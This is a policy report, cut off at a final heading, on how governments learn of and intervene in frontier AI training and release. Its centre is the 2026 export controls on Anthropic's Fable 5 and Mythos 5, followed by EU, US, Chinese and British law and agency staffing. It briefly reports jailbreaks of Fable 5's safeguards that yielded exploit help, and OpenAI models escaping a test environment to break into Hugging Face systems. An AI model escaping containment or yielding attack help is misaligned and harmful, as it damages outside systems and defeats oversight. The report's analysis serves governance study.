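UK AISI tested both models before launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report published on launch day, includes the institute's findings. Early versions of Mythos 5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on cyber tests. The institute judged that the model could attack a small company's weakly protected network if it already had a way in.

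They also tested the final version of Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. About two days later they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, though not a long attack from start to finish. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

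The American role is less clear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government among those that helped test the safeguards in the weeks before launch. The system card's chapter on cyber risks names no American agency, though it mentions one unnamed outside partner. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the original safeguards and a later version, but gave no dates. Some part of the US government probably tested the safeguards before June 9, but no agency appears to have published a result.

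Anthropic told officials several times about the June 9 launch date and they did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic later said it had received explicit approval.

Administration officials complained that Anthropic had not honored the executive order of June 2. They had told the company that Fable 5 would be the order's first test, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But agencies had until August to design the review process, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow.

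### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to speak to Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models, not just Anthropic's.

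At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported. The administration asked the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof", according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

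This was an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a license for certain exports. It covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States, where the "deemed exports" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws that were found using the jailbreak. Every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same attack demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask. Anthropic had an obvious interest in concluding that the jailbreak was not serious,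 but its comparison is more specific than anything officials have published.

Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports the administration's version, as given by David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had previously led White House AI policy. Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix the problem and that officials issued the controls reluctantly. Sources close to Anthropic deny that the company refused.

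Concern about China may have been a second reason for the export limits. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House did not raise this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak. The suspicion would help explain why the letter included Mythos 5, which was never open to the public and lacked some of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed.

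Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and reflected the government's own evaluation of the risk. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after the letter, or officials may have thought that even strong safeguards were not enough for this model. Outsiders can't tell whether either explanation is right without CAISI's findings.

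### The two legal grounds

The government did not publish the letter, but *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains its legal basis. The first ground was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a BIS regulation that lets the agency require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

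Mayer Brown's lawyers considered several parts of this new:

- Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or source code. The rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item.
- Users never received the model. They sent requests to Anthropic's servers and got answers back, and BIS had long held that remote use of software is not an export.
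- The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter required a license for foreign nationals from everywhere, including close allies.

The lawyers accepted that the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but they objected to using it to justify a worldwide restriction.

BIS sends is-informed letters fairly regularly, usually about sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that such letters often come before a public rule, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A court might also have had to consider free speech, because earlier rulings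 protected published computer code.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick which tests supported the decision, whether other public models had the same abilities, and what would get the controls lifted. In their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires before the department identifies an emerging technology.

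Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review. He said BIS doesn't necessarily need one for an is-informed letter, although the State, Defense and Energy departments do review license applications. His explanation may be enough for the military-intelligence ground, but it doesn't answer the lawmakers' question about emerging technologies.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company argued the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control law.

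Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left the judge with no active order to cancel. No court appears to have ruled on the legal questions. BIS could therefore send another developer a similar letter, and the developer would have little idea whether a court would uphold it.

### How the restrictions ended

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 organizations, all American companies or federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

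He withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic presents it as a fix for one borderline technique, so it is hard to say how much safer the model became.

Anthropic also made promises. According to *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026), Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list includes earlier government access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for the tests. These promises may matter more for future early notice than the controls,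 though Anthropic made them while the government was blocking its main product.

The two sides also lacked a common way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four things: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. With a shared standard, officials might still have scored it differently, but they would have had to explain their reasons.

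### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to officials before the action against Anthropic. In late June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch.

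A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability. Officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate, and Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company would prefer a different arrangement in the long term. OpenAI began the limited release on June 26 and opened the model to everyone on July 9.

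Nobody cited a law, and OpenAI could in principle have refused. But the request came less than two weeks after Anthropic lost its two best models in one evening.

In July CNBC reported that the government would now have to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent program. One of its sources said the decisions would go through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies' participation is "voluntary", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

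The reply may be literally accurate, since a list of early users is different from permission to release a model. The June order had already called for developers and officials to choose trusted partners together. Official approval was also not entirely new in July, because the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations in the spring.

Kessler's testimony casts doubt on how voluntary the June order's process is. When a House member asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that the industry had learned that BIS could restrict a model's spread if its developer ignored the process, according to S&P Global. A developer can still decline to submit its list, but it has to consider how BIS might respond.

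There is a reasonable case for letting officials check the names, since intelligence agencies may know about a foreign company's ties that a developer can't discover. But companies on a partner list can repair their systems first, so an unexplained refusal could leave a hospital or a foreign utility exposed. If officials had to object by a deadline and give the developer their reasons where possible, the check would keep most of its security benefit.

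### A real threat or an improvised response?

The officials' best argument is how capable the model was. In one test, Mythos 5 with its safeguards off turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks in 88 percent of attempts, compared with 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's earlier public model. If Fable 5's safeguards had failed broadly, a huge number of people would have had that ability. Officials also had a warning from a serious technical company and the NSA's view of it, and they say they asked Anthropic to act before they used the law.

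But the warning was weak evidence that the safeguards had failed broadly. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Narrower jailbreaks were no surprise, since UK AISI's first one was in the system card, which was public two days before Jassy's call. Press accounts also suggest that officials at first wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can provide.

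Export controls were also a strange way to respond to a jailbreak. A ban on foreign users would have left American criminals free to use Fable 5. The ban protected against those criminals only because Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it shut the model down completely. The ban also took Mythos 5 away from defenders and allies. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the move "baffling" because the same government had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

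The evidence that officials singled out Anthropic is mixed. Only Anthropic received a letter, and it came after months of conflict with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Officials complained as much about the company's attitude as about its safeguards. One person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the answer might simply be for everyone to feel "safe, secure and happy", which gives engineers no specific requirement to meet.

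Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The request to OpenAI also suggests that a model's level of ability mattered, whoever had built it. The difference in treatment was partly practical, because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6 and could wait, while Fable 5 already had users.

Officials seem to have had a real concern and no prepared way to deal with it. Poor relations with Anthropic probably made the response faster and harsher, but the public evidence doesn't show that they caused it.

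The administration's allies disagreed about what followed. Sacks, who had defended the controls on Anthropic, warned after the GPT-5.6 request that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. The article also cites two evaluations in which Chinese models had caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. If that is right, holding back an American model gives defenders less time than officials might expect.

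### Two months of warning

None of the three cases began with a report that a training run had started. By the time officials acted, each model was finished or nearly finished, and people could see what it did. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how an agency would treat a notice that contained only a company's name, a number of chips and some dates.

These events are better evidence of what officials do when they know a type of model is coming. Washington had known since early April that Anthropic had a model with these hacking abilities, and Mythos 5 was only modestly stronger. In June the public gained access to it, behind safeguards. Officials had about two months to decide how strong those safeguards should be, who would judge them, and what a company should do about a jailbreak. The June order started some of that work a week before the launch.

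Notice at the start of training would have given officials more time, but it could not have revealed the jailbreak, because the final safeguards did not exist yet. A few more months probably would not have helped much, since officials had not settled these questions in the two months they had.

How officials responded in June may also affect how much developers tell them in future. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that a developer that discovers a dangerous biological ability in its next model might hesitate to approach the government. Developers could also become reluctant to give voluntary notice during training. A company is more likely to report early if it expects testers and security advice than if it expects a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI ended up sharing more, but both already had close contact with officials and a lot to lose from a fight with them.

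A short head start is also unusually useful against cyber risks, because engineers can often repair software in days or weeks. Biological defenses take much longer. Governments may need to develop vaccines, stockpile protective equipment and set up systems to detect new pathogens, and a 30-day preview of a finished model would be far too short. In the earlier time budget, notice at the start of the longer training run came 205 days before release. Even that would cover only part of the work, so governments would have to start preparing without waiting for notice of any particular run.

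## Which laws let a government act before a model is released?

Among the laws of the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, only the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the authorities because a model is very large. The notice is normally due before training ends, but the Act sets no deadline for officials to act on it. China checks AI services before the public can use them, whatever the size of the training run. Three US states have passed laws on frontier developers, Congress is still debating its own, and Britain has none.

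| Law | Notice of a run | Duty to respond | Access or changes | Stopping a run or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, above 10^25 FLOP | No deadline | Both | Can restrict or withdraw a model; no clear power over training |
| US federal law | None at present | None | Some power to demand information | Export controls; emergency powers if there is a foreign interest |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | Limited | Reports and audits, no state testing | No |
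| Chinese filing rules | No | Officials review each filing | Both | Can keep a service from the public |
| Britain | No | None | Only with the developer's consent | No dedicated power |

### When a developer must notify the Commission

Article 52 of the AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission, starting from the day its model passes 10^25 FLOP or the day it knows that the model will do so. The second trigger matters more for early notice. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier examples passes 10^25 FLOP on the third day of training, so if the two weeks started only then, the Commission might not hear of a 10^26 FLOP run until day 17, when it was more than half finished.

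Suppose instead that a developer decides on April 1 to start the run on June 1. It already knows how many chips it will use, so it has to notify the Commission by April 15, 47 days before training begins. A developer could still delay notice by treating its plans as tentative, and outsiders would find it hard to prove when it "knew".

The notice has to show that the model meets the systemic-risk criterion, which may take little more than an estimate of the training compute in FLOP. Article 52 doesn't require the release date, the cluster's location or safety test results, so the AI Office would have to request them.

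A developer can argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is still classified as having systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported to it, including one below 10^25 FLOP, after considering factors such as its abilities, training data and number of users. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation.

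Designation is useful when a company stays just below the threshold, but somebody has to notice the model first. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with developers to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An engineer could use it to reveal a training run that the company had failed to report.

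### What the AI Office can do with a notice

The duty to notify has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models a year later, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments, did not change the dates for general-purpose models but postponed other parts of the Act. Rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

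The AI Office would normally use its powers in this order:

1. It demands documents and information from the developer (Article 91).
2. If these aren't enough, or if the scientific panel has raised an alert, it evaluates the model itself or appoints experts to do so (Article 92). It can require access to the model and its source code.
3. It requires the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it (Article 93).

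The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare estimated that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion. A developer can offer commitments to deal with a risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

None of these steps follows automatically from a notice. An official who learns that a run will start in June can request the safety plan and the expected release date, but is not required to. The Act does require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list does not show whether anyone has examined them.

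It is also unclear how far the powers apply before a model goes on sale. Article 2 generally excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the EU market, but the Commission's guidelines apply duties to the largest models from the start of pre-training. A developer that refused access to a partly trained model could cite Article 2 in court. An order to stop a training run would be even harder to defend, because Article 93 concerns a model's availability on the market. A company that used a model only internally might fall outside the Act altogether.

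The AI Office may get the most important facts late. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, as most of the largest have, agree to complete a report on a model's risks and safeguards before release. The office might hear about a run in April and receive the full report in September, around the day the model is released.

So far the office has mainly held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission describes these dialogues as its first choice, even now that it has formal powers, and expects to hold more. It doesn't appear to have published the number of notices or described a case in which a notice led to a test or a change to a model.

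Private talks could be doing some good, because an engineer may be franker in a meeting than in a reply drafted by lawyers. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives some idea of the likely pace of enforcement. The Commission opened its first formal case under the Act, against the social network X, within months of the Act's duties taking effect. But Lawfare notes that the early cases produced no fines in their first year, while a training run can finish in a month.

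### Does any US federal law reach training?

Congress has never passed a statute that requires notice of a training run or gives an agency a general power to stop one. The government can demand information under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. In June 2026, it used export controls to restrict two finished Anthropic models.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 could apply to some training runs. The president first has to declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The government can then block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or a foreign national has an interest. President Trump used this law as a basis for his 2021 order on foreign cloud customers.

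If a Chinese company rented 100,000 chips in Virginia, the president could probably forbid the compute provider from serving it. It would be much harder for the president to restrict an American company training a model in its own data center. Officials could argue that a foreign state might steal the weights, but they would have to identify a foreign interest in the property they wanted to control. The law also protects the exchange of information and "informational materials", and the developer might claim that protection for its model.

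Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued in spring 2026 that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview widely. The export controls two months later suggest that this claim was too strong, at least for a finished model, but no court has ruled on whether the controls were lawful.

The article proposes a power to pause a model's release if the model exceeds a danger threshold that officials have set in advance. It compares this to a stress test for a bank. Regulators would act only when the developer wanted to offer the model to the public. This would keep officials out of companies' research, but it would not address theft during training or a dangerous model that a company used only internally. The article also mentions licenses for training runs above a FLOP threshold. These would regulate training directly, but officials would have to decide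 whether to grant a license before anyone knew what the model could do.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A company can therefore come under the law by starting a run, but it doesn't have to tell the state that it has started.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also send the office summaries of catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, usually every three months. They must also publish their safety frameworks, and every frontier developer publishes a report when it releases a new model.

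The summaries on internal use are the closest thing to early notice in the state laws, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. A state official who read that an unreleased model was unusually good at hacking could alert CAISI or the NSA. But the summary might arrive three months after the company discovered this, and the official would have no right to test the model.

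New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state has already opened registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Registration gives the state a list of companies and contacts, which would save time in an emergency, but not the dates of their training runs.

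A similar Illinois law starts on the same day. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits of large developers, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could find poor security around the model weights, but a 29-day training run could begin and end between two annual audits.

None of the three laws appears to require notice that a run has begun. Just Security points out that the California and New York laws also give regulators no power to halt a release. How much they help a government act early depends mostly on what a state agency passes on to federal officials, who have the specialists and classified information.

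### China's review before public release

China intervenes at a later stage. Its 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials have interpreted this requirement broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.

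The company first tests its own model and checks its training data. It then sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and usually provides accounts so officials can test the service themselves. The provincial office reviews the file and passes it to the national regulator. If officials are dissatisfied, the company must make changes and try again. In practice, it can't open the service to the public until it has completed the process.

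A technical standard from 2024 shows what the reviewers care about. It requires companies to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks, many of which concern politically forbidden content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse.

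By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed China's national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration. The system therefore shows that a government can require review before release and keep the process running for hundreds of services. It is weaker evidence that such a review would catch a dangerous ability to attack computers or design a pathogen, because most of the tests are for other things.

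China's 2023 rules exclude companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public there. A developer can therefore finish a frontier training run and use the model internally without filing. Chinese officials may still learn about the run in other ways, for instance because the state helped pay for the data center.

### Britain's plans

Britain has no law that requires notice of a training run or lets officials demand access to an unreleased model, so UK AISI still depends on developers' consent.

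Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers must notify the government before acquiring control of certain companies in sensitive fields, including AI. Ministers then have 30 working days to clear the deal or begin a full investigation, and they can block it. But the law applies to changes of ownership, so a British company that trained a dangerous model without selling any shares would not have to notify the government.

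In July 2024 the British government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not passed any. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement on human control of AI, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. For now, a British agency that receives notice of a run can offer help and ask for access.

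### Bills in Congress

Several American bills would create new duties or powers. None appears to have become law by early December 2026, and none appears to require routine notice that a training run has started.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | What officials could do | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Report dangerous capabilities and incidents within seven days | Investigate whether companies comply | House committee, June 2026 |
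| FRONTIER Act | Publish safety reports; report incidents within 72 hours; larger firms register and hire auditors | Suspend development, use or release in an emergency | House committee, September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to slow or shut down their models | Order emergency action | Introduced July 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Submit the largest models for testing before release | Test them at the Energy Department | Introduced September 2025 |
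| Senate negotiators' draft | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Block the release of unsafe models | No published text in September 2026 |

Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by September 17 without reaching the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

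The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) comes closest to providing useful information during training. The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers were covered. Those developers would have to report accidents and certain model abilities, including the ability to help with serious cyberattacks or biological weapons.

If a developer found on day 60 of a 145-day run that its partly trained model could break into power-plant equipment, it would have to report this by day 67. If it released the model 60 days after pre-training ended, Commerce would then have 138 days before release to warn power companies and arrange tests. This assumes that the model was already covered and that the developer was looking for such an ability. The bill doesn't require tests during training, so a company that didn't want to find such an ability early could delay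 testing.

Commerce would have to inform congressional leaders within 48 hours of a report of imminent or ongoing serious harm. It could share reports with other agencies, but the bill doesn't require it to test the model or warn anyone else. The government couldn't use a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. Officials could clearly use the report to warn a power company, but it is less clear whether they could use it to justify restricting the model.

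*Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Nathaniel Moran's office, argues that the country has no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong. The bill's protection against regulation is a reasonable way to encourage frank reports, but it also means that a company could report a serious problem and face no immediate consequence unless officials treated it as a security risk.

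**The FRONTIER Act** would provide the clearest power to stop a run. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with four colleagues. Developers with large revenues and AI budgets would have to register their owners and contact details before developing a frontier model. As in New York, officials would know whom to contact from the registration, but not when the next run starts.

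Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term covers certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order. If Commerce served one on June 1, the developer would have until June 11 to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The order would lapse by July 16 unless a final order replaced it. A final order issued on July 16 would last until October 14, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Courts generally couldn't review the provisional order until the final order was issued, but a company could still bring a constitutional claim.

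These deadlines would make it hard for officials to impose a restriction and forget about it, but they start only when the Secretary acts. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, objects that nothing would oblige the Secretary to act on an incident report. Only the independent organizations checking roughly five of the largest developers would have to tell the Secretary about an imminent danger, and they would have to do so within 72 hours. The commentary also criticizes the bill for providing no investigators with subpoena power and no money for the new office, though developers would pay fees to cover the cost of registration.

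Notice of a training run alone would rarely satisfy section 8, because Commerce would need information from inside the company, such as an alarming test result or evidence of an escape.

Section 8 would also be the government's only way to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not use that risk to justify another export-control letter like the one in June. They might still give a different reason, such as a risk that a foreign intelligence service would get the model, and a court would have to decide whether they were avoiding the law.

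The AI Kill Switch Act conflicts with the FRONTIER Act because it would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes a duty to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, Homeland Security might hold a power that the FRONTIER Act reserved for Commerce.

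The case for powers over internal use became stronger in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a restricted test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A power that applied only from release would have come too late for such an incident. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, uses the incident to argue for mandatory standards.

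### Objections to the bills

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to the audits and data sharing in the Great American AI Act, a June draft that was developed into the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act lets developers remove trade secrets from published reports and impose security rules on auditors. This addresses some of the objections, but companies would still have to pay for the audits and open their records to outsiders.

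The president could also veto a bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects any bill to need the approval of an administration that prefers light regulation, and sees this as a chance for rules that address the main dangers without slowing innovation. But in June the administration was willing to restrict models when officials were worried enough.

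State laws may be a bigger obstacle. The June draft would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act's narrower override covers disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but would still displace much of what California, New York and Illinois require.

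Supporters want one national standard so that developers don't have to report the same incident under several sets of rules. That would save companies work and might give officials more consistent information. The risk is that Congress removes the state duties and a court later strikes down the federal ones. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill doesn't make the ban on state rules depend on the federal duties, so the ban could survive without them. The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing the June draft as written, but thought a version with a narrower override of state law and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

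Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate negotiators' draft would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators disagree about who should test models. The Democratic negotiator, Amy Klobuchar, wants developers to work with government experts on testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that the government has to do the checking at first because an independent private market for it doesn't exist yet.

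A duty to test can also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory CAISI tests before release. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could release the model if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. If several models arrived at once, a small team might finish testing only the first in time. A longer deadline would give CAISI more time to finish, but it would also let an understaffed agency delay a harmless model.

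## Do agencies have the staff and procedures to respond?

Agencies could read a notice of a frontier training run and make some calls about it, but most have few specialists to spare for any follow-up work. Hiring more after the notice arrives can easily take longer than the run. No government appears to have published a procedure that sets out who does what with such a notice.

### Staff and budgets

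The table lists the bodies most likely to be involved. The budgets cover everything each body does.

| Body | Likely part in handling a notice | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Checks on foreign customers; export controls | About $191 million (fiscal 2025) |
| CAISI | Tests of the model | About $15 million (fiscal 2026) |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Security help; expertise for tests | The NSA's budget is classified |
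| CISA | Warnings to power companies, banks and others | About $3 billion (fiscal 2025); lost about a third of its staff in the year to June 2026 |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordination from the White House | A few dozen staff (June 2026) |
| EU AI Office | Supervision of developers under the AI Act | More than 125 staff (2025) |
| UK AISI | Tests, with the developer's consent | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff (2025) |

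BIS and CISA have much larger budgets than CAISI, but BIS has to license and police exports of many kinds of goods, and CISA defends the networks of most civilian federal agencies. The EU AI Office also promotes research and the use of AI, so only some of its staff supervise the largest models.

The Office of the National Cyber Director has a lot of work for its size. It reportedly led much of the drafting of the June 2026 order and has a say in nearly every step of it, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Horizon's guide for people considering government jobs. Some of the office's AI specialists had recently left. CISA was on its third acting director. BIS had just helped to restrict two models, but neither the order nor the White House's memorandum of the same month gave it a task.

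CAISI does the work most relevant to a notice, but it is short of money. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's funding at $10 million from Congress for fiscal 2026 plus a share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The institute estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead, so CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 43 such people if it spent nothing on computing power or contractors. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so part of any budget increase in 2027 would go to replacing it.

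The administration requested $27 million for CAISI for 2027, but it prepared that request before the release of Mythos Preview. The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan asked of it. That includes following foreign AI and shaping international standards, so handling training notices alone would cost less. The most relevant work, which is building tests, running them and tracking new models, would cost about $38 million, excluding computing power and support staff.

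FedScoop reported in July that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising CAISI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying it wasn't yet possible to know exactly what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have supported it.

CAISI also lacks a full-time leader. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became CAISI's acting head in July, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). ABC News called the center "tiny" in November.

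Outside companies can do some of the work. In October, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a set of chemistry tests called DualChem through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Agencies can use these tests to help judge a model's chemical risks, but they would still need chemists to interpret a worrying score.

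The NSA has one of the government's largest groups of cyber specialists. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Access is useful only if the agency has people free to examine the models. The NSA's AI Security Center already works with CAISI on tests and contributes to a study of how to run commercial models on the most secret government systems.

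Britain spends a larger share of its government budget on its testing body than the United States does. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match that share.

### What $8 million would buy

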